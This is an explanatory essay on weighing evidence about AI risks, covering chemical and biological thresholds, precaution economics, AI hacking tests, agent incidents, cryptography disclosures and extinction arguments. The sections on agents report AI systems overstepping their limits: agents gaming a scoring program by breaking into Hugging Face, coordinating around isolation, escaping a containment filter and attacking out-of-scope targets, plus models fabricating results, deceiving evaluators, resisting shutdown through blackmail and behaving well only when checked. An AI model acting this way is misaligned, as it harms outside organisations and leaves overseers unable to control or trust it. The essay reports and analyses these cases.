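A company that finds its model harmless can sell it with fewer restrictions, so it has a reason to interpret unclear results as evidence of safety. It may also gain from making its model sound powerful, as critics suspected in 2019. Both motives are reasons for someone outside the company to check its ratings, though neither shows that a particular rating is wrong.

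*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on LessWrong, attempts such a check from public documents. The review agrees that the model is probably below CB-2. But it notes that the decision depended heavily on the judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. It also suggests that one automated test gave the model too little computing time to show its full ability. Anthropic had let outsiders examine the model for some other risks, but it disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk.

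Outside testing is possible. SecureBio, an organisation that specialises in biological security, tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI, according to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*.

Developers also write the thresholds. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold in 2026, a change the company called a clarification. The old version covered models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new one requires a model to be able to replace world-leading specialists through the whole development of a new weapon, which sounds harder to reach.

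The new wording appeared with Claude Opus 4.8 in May. In June, Anthropic judged that its next major model, Mythos 5, was also below CB-2. *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of the system card for that release, calls this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and says that without safeguards the model could significantly help attackers who already had good resources. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Mythos 5 would also have stayed below the old threshold.

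### The evidence dilemma

A government that acts early may adopt a measure that turns out to be useless or harmful, but waiting for proof may mean acting too late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* explains that AI systems are improving faster than researchers can gather evidence about them.

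One response is an if-then commitment, in which a company or a regulator decides in advance what it will do if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. In the Carnegie Endowment's example, if a model can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must make sure that consumers can't easily get that help from it, and must store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. If the developer can't do both, it should delay the model, and perhaps stop further development.

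Such a commitment can appeal to people who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive. Someone who thinks it is a year away gets a promise of safeguards by then, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects to pay for little more than the tests.

It is hard to know when the condition has been met. The ideal experiment, which nobody should run, would tell novices to make and release a real weapon using an AI model and basic equipment, and compare them with a group without AI. The essay suggests substituting harmless laboratory tasks, as Hong and colleagues did a year later, but notes that such studies are slow and expensive. Developers have mostly relied on written tests instead.

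Those tests are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably not dangerous, but one that passes may or may not be. By 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached the top of the scale on many of Anthropic's tests, according to *Section 2*, a set of notes on its system card. When a model scores that high, the tests can't rule out danger, so the developer has to rely on expert judgement.

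The essay proposes leaving a margin by adding safeguards when tests suggest that the ability is near. The precautionary labels of 2025 follow this approach. Anthropic's policy has since moved partly away from simple thresholds. According to the notes, a version adopted in February 2026 gives less weight to yes-or-no answers and more to an overall assessment of risk. That may describe an uncertain situation more honestly, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to say that the company has broken a promise.

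*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, another LessWrong post, objects that people tend to get used to each new AI ability. It argues that a commitment written in 2020 might have called for a pause once AI systems began to behave deceptively. Models have now done this or come close, and development has continued. The post concludes that companies should pause. But nobody agreed to this imagined commitment, and someone writing in 2020 might have chosen the wrong threshold. The argument works better as a reason to publish commitments early, before anyone knows which company they will inconvenience.

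A company's promise also covers only its own models. Anyone who can download a model can remove its training to refuse dangerous requests. A filter on ChatGPT doesn't affect specialised AI tools for biology either. According to a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 23% of the best-performing tools have high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those are fully open. Only 3% of 375 tools surveyed had any safeguards.

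### When a precaution is worth its cost

A simple rule from decision theory helps when the danger is uncertain. Take a precaution if

p × L > C

where p is the probability that the precaution averts a loss, L is the size of the loss, and C is what the precaution costs. A 1% chance of averting a loss of $100 billion justifies spending up to $1 billion. As with fire insurance, the spending can be right even if the loss never comes.

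People often apply this rule using the chance of an attack, when they should use the chance that the precaution would avert one. If the chance of an attack is 1% and a filter would stop half of all attacks, the filter has a 0.5% chance of averting one, so it is worth at most $500 million. A filter that every attacker could avoid by downloading another model would be worth almost nothing, however frightening the attack.

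The rule also shows why the trial didn't end the argument. Suppose that, without AI, the chance of a novice causing an outbreak is one in 1,000 each year, and that the outbreak would cost $1 trillion. Suppose too that AI changes that chance by the same factor as it changed success at a typical task in the trial.

| Effect of AI on the chance of success | Change in expected loss per year |
|---|---|
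| 0.74 times (low end of the range) | $260 million less |
| 1.42 times (central estimate) | $420 million more |
| 2.62 times (high end) | $1.62 billion more |

The starting figures are invented, and success at a laboratory task is only a rough proxy for success at an attack. But the example shows that an effect too small for a trial of 153 people to detect could still justify spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on precautions.

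A precaution can harm other people as well as cost the developer money. A filter that refuses a student's ordinary question wastes a few minutes, but one that refuses a vaccine researcher could delay a treatment, and people might die as a result. Anthropic's broader safeguards on Opus 5.5 limit some research uses that could do good as well as harm. The company would need to know how often that happens to apply the rule properly.

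### "A huge loss can justify anything"

The precautionary principle, which is part of European environmental and health law, holds that a lack of full proof does not justify ignoring a serious danger. Critics such as Cass Sunstein object that it can justify almost any restriction. If the imagined loss is $100 trillion, even a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing it would justify spending $1 billion. When nobody knows the true probability, a campaigner can pick a number that gives the desired answer.

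Sunstein also argues that a strong version of the principle contradicts itself. Every option, including a ban, carries some danger, so a rule against taking risks would forbid them all.

That second argument suggests a reply to the first. A fair calculation has to include the harms of the precaution, which can also be huge. If a ban on AI in biology delayed a vaccine during the next pandemic, a great many people could die. When large losses are possible with or without the precaution, precaution is not automatically the better choice.

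A precaution breaks even when the probability that it averts a loss equals its cost divided by the size of the loss. A $10 million filter against a $100 billion loss breaks even at 0.01%. If one expert puts the chance that the filter averts the loss at 0.1% and another puts it at 5%, both should want the filter. If it cost $1 billion instead, it would break even at 1%, and only the second expert should want it. In that case, it may be better to start with a cheaper, reversible precaution and pay for research that narrows the range of estimates.

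European law also requires proportionality, meaning that a measure's likely costs mustn't grossly outweigh its likely benefits. All of these replies still need a rough probability. They work well for filters, tests and secure storage, whose costs are modest compared with an epidemic's, but less well for measures that would cost trillions, where a small change in a guessed probability can change whether the measure seems justified.

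### How often are alarms false?

If regulators often acted on imaginary dangers, that would be a reason to demand more proof. Hansen and Tickner's 2013 study for the European Environment Agency, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 alleged cases of this in environmental or health policy. It counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted and scientists were later highly confident that the danger didn't exist.

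| What they concluded | Number of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | About a third | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | About a third | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| No regulator had acted | Part of the remaining third | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | Part of the remaining third | Nuclear power |
| The precaution might have created another risk | Part of the remaining third | Nitrites in cured meat |
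| The alarm was false | 4 | The 1976 swine flu vaccinations |

The other three false alarms were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, US limits on irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize against a crop disease that did little damage that year.

Swine flu shows that a reasonable decision can lead to a false alarm. After twelve soldiers at a US army base caught a new strain and one died, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country at a cost of $135 million. Recent flu pandemics had cost the United States $3.9 billion and $7 billion. Assuming vaccination could have prevented the whole loss, the programme would have broken even if the chance of a pandemic was roughly 2% to 3.5%. The chance must have looked higher, because new strains had always led to major epidemics before.

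The epidemic never came. Officials stopped the programme after reports of a rare nerve disease among vaccinated people, including six deaths by mid-December. Lawsuits then cost the government about as much as the vaccinations had. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the committee never properly discussed this. Storing it might have led to more deaths if an epidemic had spread quickly, but because none came, it would have avoided most of the harm.

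Hansen and Tickner conclude that people worry too much about false alarms, but their count of four false alarms in 88 cases is weaker support for this than it seems. They drew their cases largely from the writings of people who oppose regulation, so the count shows that many of those people's examples were weak, not what share of all precautions were unnecessary. If all the unsettled cases had turned out to be harmless, the count would have been about 33.

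Their definition also leaves out false fears that did harm without any regulation. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, but fear of one led parents in Britain to have their children vaccinated less often. That was a harmful false alarm in the ordinary sense of the words. Their study appeared in a series about warnings that authorities had ignored. A later chapter, the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, attributes much of the resistance to precaution to vested interests and to scientists who demand very strong evidence, so readers can expect some sympathy for early action in the series.

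The study applies only partly to AI. Saccharin stayed the same while scientists studied it for decades, but an AI model tested this year may be obsolete next year. AI risks also include attackers, who can respond to precautions. The four false alarms had too little in common to provide a formula for spotting the next one.

Past cases are more useful for judging how much harm a mistaken precaution can do. The false alarm over food irradiation did fairly little harm, because people had other ways to make food safe. A mistaken chatbot filter can do little harm for a similar reason, if a company lets qualified biologists bypass it and loosens it when evidence shows it is too strict. Officials had no similar way to undo vaccinations already given.

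If no attack happens, it will be hard to tell whether a filter prevented one or was never needed. The blocked requests might help show which is true. If outside experts could examine a sample under strict confidentiality, they could estimate how many came from people trying to do harm and how many from students and researchers, and judge whether the blocked answers would have provided anything a search engine wouldn't.

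## Break-ins to computer systems, by people and by AI agents

Computer break-ins happen every day, and many victims eventually notice, so there is far more evidence about AI and hacking than about AI and biological weapons. Hacking was also the AI risk that most Americans rated as high in October 2026.

People fear that criminals and spies will use AI to break into computers, and also that AI agents will break in without anyone telling them to. These problems need different remedies. An AI company can close a criminal's account, but that doesn't work when an agent misbehaves in a test, because the company itself is running the agent.

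### The tests of 2023 and 2024

In 2023, the organisation now called METR tested four AI agents on 12 practical tasks, including a targeted phishing attack. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

Many later tests used "capture the flag" challenges, in which a contestant must find a piece of text hidden in a deliberately flawed system. In 2024, OpenAI gave GPT-4o ten attempts at each challenge. The model solved 19% of the high-school-level challenges, none at university level and 1% at professional level, and OpenAI rated its cyber risk "Low". The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), had similar results in May 2024. Several models solved simple challenges but struggled with university-level ones, and none could plan and carry out a long series of actions.

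Researchers at Stanford University built a harder benchmark, Cybench, from 40 professional competition tasks. The AI models tested solved only tasks that the fastest human team had finished in 11 minutes or less. The hardest task had taken people almost 25 hours.

All this was consistent with Kapoor and colleagues' finding in early 2024 that automated searches for software flaws posed little added risk. That was accurate for the models of the time but soon became outdated. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" for cyber risk, as a precaution. In September, GPT-6 Astra became the company's first model at the top level, "Critical".

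OpenAI rates a model "High" if the model could remove existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. A "Critical" model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help. OpenAI rewrote its rating scheme in 2025, so "Low" in 2024 isn't strictly comparable with the later labels. The exact size of the change is uncertain, but within two years OpenAI went from a model that failed every university-level exercise to one whose full hacking ability it offers only to a small group of testers.

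### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

AISI tracks the length of the longest cyber tasks that AI models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, and in May it found that the newest models exceeded even that trend. At the February rate, task length would grow almost sixfold in a year, compared with about 2.8-fold at the November rate.

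AISI also built a simulated company network in which a model must complete 32 steps in sequence to take full control. No model completed all 32 until April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

Models had been getting steadily closer to completing an attack before then. GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 9.8 with the same computing budget. One model reached step 22 in its best attempt. A test that counts only completed attacks can miss this kind of progress for years.

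Three successes in ten is also a rough measurement, because the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If it were 30%, an attacker who tried five times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7^5).

That calculation applies only to the simulation, which differs from a defended network mostly in ways that make an attack easier. AISI's network had no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. Its designers had also made sure that there was a way through. Suppose that, in a real company, someone had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps. The chance of getting through unnoticed would be 0.95^32, or about 19%, and the overall chance of success would fall from 30% to about 6%.

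AISI therefore said it couldn't be sure that the model could attack well-defended systems. But many real networks aren't well defended. A small clinic may have nobody watching its computers at night, and in that respect it resembles the simulation more than a bank does.

### Spies and criminals

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about an operation it had discovered that September. The attackers used Claude to target about 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic said with high confidence that the Chinese state had sponsored the operation.

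Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each attack. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. For instance, it claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. The attackers had to check its results, so AI reduced the human labour needed but didn't replace everyone, as in office work.

Outside experts criticised Anthropic's account. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the company had published none of the technical traces that defenders normally use to check whether the same attackers have targeted them. Dan Tentler, another security specialist, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused people in the industry of using dubious studies to scare politicians into regulating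 open models.

The missing traces are the most serious of these objections, because without them outsiders had to take Anthropic's word that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The company had mixed motives, since the report embarrassed it by showing that spies had used its product but also advertised how capable the product was. The critics gave good reasons to doubt the exact share, but much weaker ones to doubt that the operation took place.

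In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and demand money for it. In February 2026, Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking criminal or small group with limited technical skill had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries in about five weeks. These attackers usually gave up on well-protected systems and moved on to easier ones.

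Amazon's case is the most informative about the risk AI adds. A skilled team could have done everything the attackers did without AI, but these attackers apparently weren't skilled. The case also suggests that ordinary precautions still worked against people who relied on AI.

### Lists of attacks on social media

Lists of supposed AI attacks spread quickly on social media. Each entry makes at least three claims: that someone broke in, that AI was involved, and that AI made a difference. A victim can often confirm the break-in. Showing that AI was involved usually requires records from the AI company or files the attackers left behind. Showing that AI made a difference requires the kind of comparison that Kapoor and colleagues asked for.

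Many entries may fail on the first claim. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* calls 2026 a year of unprecedented cyberattacks, outages and patching, but an outage isn't necessarily an attack. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, cites a recent outage at the US Federal Aviation Administration as an example of the havoc network changes can cause. Someone who saw only the cancelled flights could easily have blamed hackers. A long list also isn't necessarily well supported, since ten entries can come from one report that ten websites rewrote.

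### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data for researchers and programmers. Attackers broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, and the company disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that a swarm of its own agents was probably responsible, and moved to contain them.

OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. On 26 August, the company published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, published theirs. According to METR, about 1,200 agents were involved. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

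METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers to their test. This is a familiar problem in AI development. Developers train agents to get high scores, and an agent may then look for ways to raise its score that the developers never intended.

METR concluded that attacking Hugging Face was a means to a better score, which makes malice an unlikely explanation. This is only partly reassuring, because a break-in causes a company much the same problems whether or not the intruder meant harm. Almost any goal could lead an agent to break into someone else's computer if it contained something useful. A TechCentral.ie columnist who finds most predictions of AI doom worthless similarly argues that competent AI, rather than conscious AI, is the danger to take seriously.

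METR's evidence on motive also has limits. The investigators studied the agents' behaviour and written reasoning, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect what produced its actions. The 700 agents that joined may not have shared a single motive, and about 500 of the 1,200 didn't join.

Bad containment contributed as much to the break-in as the agents' behaviour did. If the isolation had worked, the agents could not have coordinated or reached an outside company. Supervision was also poor. OpenAI didn't know what 1,200 of its agents were doing in time to stop them. It identified its agents as the likely attackers a week after the attack ended, and four days after the victim had announced it.

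The incident is therefore strong evidence that agents can break into a real organisation without instructions. The numbers of agents and messages measure the size of the operation but not the damage it did.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused one type of training for its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

### Other agents that went too far

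On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, had broken into three real organisations during tests going back to April. Mythos 5 had made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic blamed mistakes in the test setup.

A misconfigured test is a different kind of failure from the one at OpenAI. If an agent told to attack a practice network is connected to the real internet by mistake, it may treat a real company as part of the exercise. The people who ran the test are then mostly to blame, but a careful human tester would probably have noticed that something was wrong and stopped. The fault also went unnoticed for months, and Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

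Meta and Google have disclosed cases too, so one company's carelessness can't explain the whole pattern. One Meta case, from March 2026, was a data exposure rather than a break-in. An agent posted technical advice on an internal forum without asking permission. An employee followed the advice and made a change that, for about two hours, let engineers see company and user data they weren't authorized to see.

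In September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter meant to contain it and put questions to an outside chatbot. This seems to have done little harm. The company had also disclosed that over the summer its agents had probed US government websites for a way in, which is less serious than breaking in. OpenAI paused training and other work with its most capable models, and later shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

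Controlled tests can show how often agents behave like this, which incidents can't. In September, AISI reported testing an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model attacked targets outside the limits of the exercise without being asked to. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3% of runs. The test was designed to study misbehaviour, so ordinary users shouldn't expect a rate anywhere near 29%. But the newer model was more than four times as likely to do this, which counts against the hope that agents will behave better simply because they are more capable.

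### Anthropic's papers on encryption

Attackers very rarely target even bad cryptography, because mistakes in the software around it are easier to exploit, according to a security expert quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*. In late 2026, people began to worry that AI might break the mathematics behind encryption.

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never communicated agree on a secret key even if someone is listening. It relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve. For RSA, one of the most widely used systems, the problem is finding the prime factors of a huge number. Elliptic-curve systems use a different problem. A large enough quantum computer could solve both, so the US standards agency, NIST, has approved replacements known as post-quantum cryptography. Two of these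 use lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions.

Experts already disagreed in October about how far AI might outperform people at breaking codes. In *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis*, Schneier (2026) described posts by the cryptographer Matthew Green on the question as rather pessimistic, but was more optimistic himself because cryptographers build in large safety margins.

Rumours of a breakthrough spread in late November. On 29 November, an Anthropic researcher posted a link to the new website of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 independent cryptographers. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, points out the irony that news of a group formed to give calm advice made people more alarmed.

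The next day, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on the work of an unreleased Claude model. Their most prominent result was a new method that a quantum computer could use to attack the kind of lattice in NIST's standards. Anthropic had shown its results to several of the cryptographers two weeks earlier, and the panel published its response the same day as the papers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the new method would need vastly more computing than older attacks, which are already far from practical. Even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards.

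An attack can be a mathematical advance and still be useless, because mathematicians often judge a method by how the number of steps grows as the problem gets larger. Suppose an old attack takes 2^(0.3n) steps on a problem of size n, and a new one takes 2^(20 × (log₂ n)²). These formulas are invented, but the second grows roughly as Anthropic's method does.

| Size of the problem (n) | Old attack | New attack |
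|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^77 steps | 2^1,280 steps |
| 65,536 | 2^19,661 steps | 2^5,120 steps |

The new attack is far better on the huge problem, which nobody uses, but far worse on the small one. NIST's lattice standards keep n at 256. Their stronger versions add more components of that size instead of making them larger, so they get no closer to the sizes at which the new method works better.

CIRG expected researchers to improve the attack soon, and said it mattered most whether the improvements would make real systems easier to break. Anthropic agreed that its results did not affect today's security in practice, but said they lowered its long-term confidence in this kind of lattice. It had found no better attack using ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the special structure that makes NIST's versions efficient.

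The panel recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography. It also advised organisations to design systems that can switch quickly from one cryptographic method to another, and to combine methods that rely on different mathematics.

### The secret discoveries

Two days later, on 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the NSA said that these discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computers, presented a "significant threat". The agency told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods immediately.

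The same day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber office said in a joint statement that the recent advances didn't present "an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, endorsed the government's guidance.

Many readers connected these statements with Anthropic's papers. At first, outsiders couldn't tell whether they were right. Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the NSA hadn't said whether the private disclosures went beyond what was already public. But an unnamed US official told the Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times. Matishak and Martin (2026) also noted in *Feds* that the NSA's guidance left the lattice standards unchanged. Urging everyone to adopt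 those standards would have been odd if Anthropic's papers had prompted the alarm.

| | Anthropic's papers | The private disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Public since | 30 November | Existence only, 2 December |
| What they concern | New lattice-based standards | Some cryptography now in use, not named |
| Who can check them | Anyone with the expertise | Officials and the companies involved |
| Assessment | No practical effect at present | A significant threat, but not an immediate and widespread one |

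Knodel's conclusion that there is plenty of time relies on CIRG's assessment, so it is well supported for the published papers but not for discoveries that CIRG hadn't publicly assessed.

### How to weigh a warning when the evidence is secret

Even without seeing the evidence, a reader can tell that the two government statements can both be true. They sound contradictory, but the agencies denied only a threat that was both immediate and widespread. A method that could break common encryption in five years would fit both statements, and so would one that could already break a few rare systems.

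The NSA also warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later. This makes a future weakness a present problem for some people. The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple rule, which is to worry if

x + y > z

where x is how long the data must stay secret, y is how long it will take to replace the encryption, and z is how long it will be until someone can break it. If a hospital must protect its records for 25 years and needs five years to upgrade, it should worry about any break within the next 30. A bank's login code that expires in a minute is at risk only if the break comes before the upgrade is complete. The NSA protects secrets that may last for decades, so "significant threat" could be right for the NSA and alarming for a person who only wants to shop online.

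Officials' instructions can reveal more about a danger than their descriptions of it. The NSA told operators to look for several methods, including all but two types of elliptic curve. In *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) takes this to imply a break in elliptic-curve systems. He quotes Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library and suspects 256-bit curves in particular. Valsorda also noticed that the NSA has reversed its earlier advice and now accepts a mixture of old and new methods because it is the quickest upgrade available.

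As Matishak and Martin point out, the NSA doesn't currently approve any of those methods for national security systems, so it might have listed them for that reason alone. It also suggested RSA with longer, 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. That may be prudent for planning, but the NSA would be unlikely to recommend any form of RSA, even temporarily, if it thought RSA was about to be broken.

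Schneier later added that a reliable source had told him that P-256, a very common 256-bit curve, was broken. He cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They may call a method broken once someone finds an attack faster than its designers promised, even if the attack would still take centuries. He had already warned in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (Schneier, 2026) that there is a big difference between a result that shocks the field and one that lets someone read real traffic. P-256 is still a guess, though the one anonymous source makes it a better guess than RSA.

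Motives also matter, though they rarely settle whether a claim is true. Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public, and a company can benefit from appearing to have a model that worries governments. The NSA's motives are less clear. Part of its job is to intercept foreign communications, and it makes that harder when it urges everyone to use stronger encryption. But many cryptographers distrust the agency, which has secretly put weaknesses into standards before, according to Soghoian. Readers might wonder whether it has a hidden way into the new methods.

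CIRG's advice helps address that suspicion. The panel recommended the same move two days before the NSA's announcement, on the basis of published research. It also encouraged combining systems that rely on different mathematics. If an organisation properly combines an old method with a new one, an attacker has to break both, so a hidden weakness in the new method wouldn't be enough.

The decision to upgrade therefore hardly depends on the secret evidence. President Trump had already ordered federal agencies in June to move their most important systems by 2030 and 2031 and the rest by 2035, and Google had recommended a deadline of 2029. The secret evidence matters mainly for deciding how fast to upgrade. Soghoian warns that a rushed upgrade would cost far more than a planned one and could bring down important systems. As with biological precautions, hurrying is worth the extra cost only if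 it prevents a large enough loss, and outsiders can't estimate that without knowing what the companies found.

People with access can check on the public's behalf. Hours before the lattice papers appeared, two members of Congress asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and government officials, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. NIST has promised a revised timetable for retiring the older methods. A much earlier date for elliptic curves than for RSA would support Valsorda's guess. The best evidence would come from publishing the discoveries, once that is safe, so that independent cryptographers could do for them what CIRG did for Anthropic's papers.

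Most people won't have to replace any encryption themselves, because their browser, phone and bank will do it through software updates. Installing these promptly is a good precaution even if the secret discoveries turn out to be minor, because updates also fix the ordinary flaws that most hackers use.

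## Human extinction

The fear that AI will kill everyone cannot be checked in the way that cryptographers may eventually check the secret discoveries about encryption. As with biological weapons, waiting for proof could be fatal, and years without a catastrophe would be weak reassurance, especially because the fear is mostly about systems more capable than today's.

The past is also of little help in estimating the risk of human extinction. Insurers can price fire insurance because some houses burn down every year. Humans have never gone extinct, but anyone alive to check would find that, however great the danger had been.

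Fear of human extinction from AI became front-page news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of racing to build systems they couldn't control. His colleague Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, publicly agreed and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

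Many leading AI scientists and executives had already signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* in 2023. Its single sentence ranks the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but gives no probability and doesn't explain how extinction would happen. The usual explanation has four steps:

1. AI systems surpass people at most kinds of work.
2. Their goals are not reliably the ones their developers intended.
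3. They gain the means to act on those goals.
4. People can't correct them in time.

This is an argument about losing control. Someone could also use AI to kill people on purpose, which wouldn't require the second step.

### Will AI surpass people at most work?

Benchmark scores have risen quickly, and AI researchers expect much more progress. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed them four times, asks when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016, the researchers' combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2061. By December 2024, that date had moved up to 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the latest results. But when AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, the answer was 2098. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap suggests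 that neither date is reliable.

AI progress might also speed itself up. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that some AI systems can already propose and test changes to themselves, including changes that make them better at improving themselves further. It adds that this doesn't demonstrate self-sustaining acceleration.

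Yann LeCun thinks that large language models will never reach human-level intelligence, because text contains too little of what a child learns by watching and handling things. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites similar doubts in a survey of 475 members of a leading AI association, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence.

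That survey predates the big gains of 2025 and 2026, and LeCun's objection applies to only one method. He left Meta to work on another, which is meant to learn how the physical world behaves. If he succeeds, AI could still surpass people, but later and by a different method.

### Will it have the goals its developers intended?

Developers train a model with rewards rather than writing a list of goals into it, so it may learn something that merely coincided with those rewards. This probably happened with the agents that attacked Hugging Face to get a better test score. The broadcaster TVW reports that, in simulations, models have also tried to deceive evaluators and to blackmail a fictional supervisor who was about to shut them down.

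Researchers designed some of those simulations so that blackmail was one of the few ways to avoid a shutdown. The results therefore show that models can resort to blackmail under pressure, but they give little indication of how often models would do so in a real office.

In 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a more basic objection. They argued that people want to dominate one another because evolution made them that way, and that an intelligent machine needn't have any such drive. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that even without that drive, a robot sent to fetch coffee would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't fetch coffee when it is off. Researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that very different goals can all give a system reasons to keep running and to acquire resources.

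Russell answers the claim that AI would need a lust for power to be dangerous. His argument doesn't show that a real model will resist being switched off, because developers can also train a model to accept it. Nobody knows how well that training will hold in much more capable systems.

Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that a system that badly misunderstood its instructions would fail at small jobs first, and nobody would then trust it with a big one. This argument is persuasive for ordinary mistakes, but less so for a system that behaves properly only when someone is checking. Current models can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

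### Could it gain enough power?

AI systems might endanger humanity without seizing power. David Krueger, who runs a non-profit concerned with large-scale AI risks, told the Los Angeles Times that people already delegate decisions to AI, including whom to kill in war, and hand over more power as they automate more of the economy. Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance of extinction at about 10%, thinks that AI could cause chaos merely by talking to people, and could also design viruses, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*.

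Causing human extinction would be much harder than causing chaos, though. People live on remote islands and in polar research stations, and a disease that killed 99% of humanity would leave about 80 million survivors. AI also depends on chips and electricity that people produce, so a system that killed those people before robots could do their jobs would soon stop working.

One answer is that AI could wait until robots were available. Another is that it might cause human extinction without setting out to kill anyone. Large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived, though probably few hunters wanted to exterminate a species. The comparison shows that a more capable species can be deadly without malice, but it is limited because people build AI systems and decide how many to run, a kind of control the animals never had over humans.

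### Would people notice and stop it?

OpenAI took a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, even though, as far as anyone knows, the agents were not planning to hide for months.

Narayanan and Kapoor think people have many ways to keep control of even very capable AI systems. A company can give an AI agent only the permissions it needs, record what it does, install automatic cut-offs, and use other AI systems as monitors. The company then needn't rely on every model having perfect goals, just as banks don't rely on every cashier being honest. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of supervision to make up a growing share of human work.

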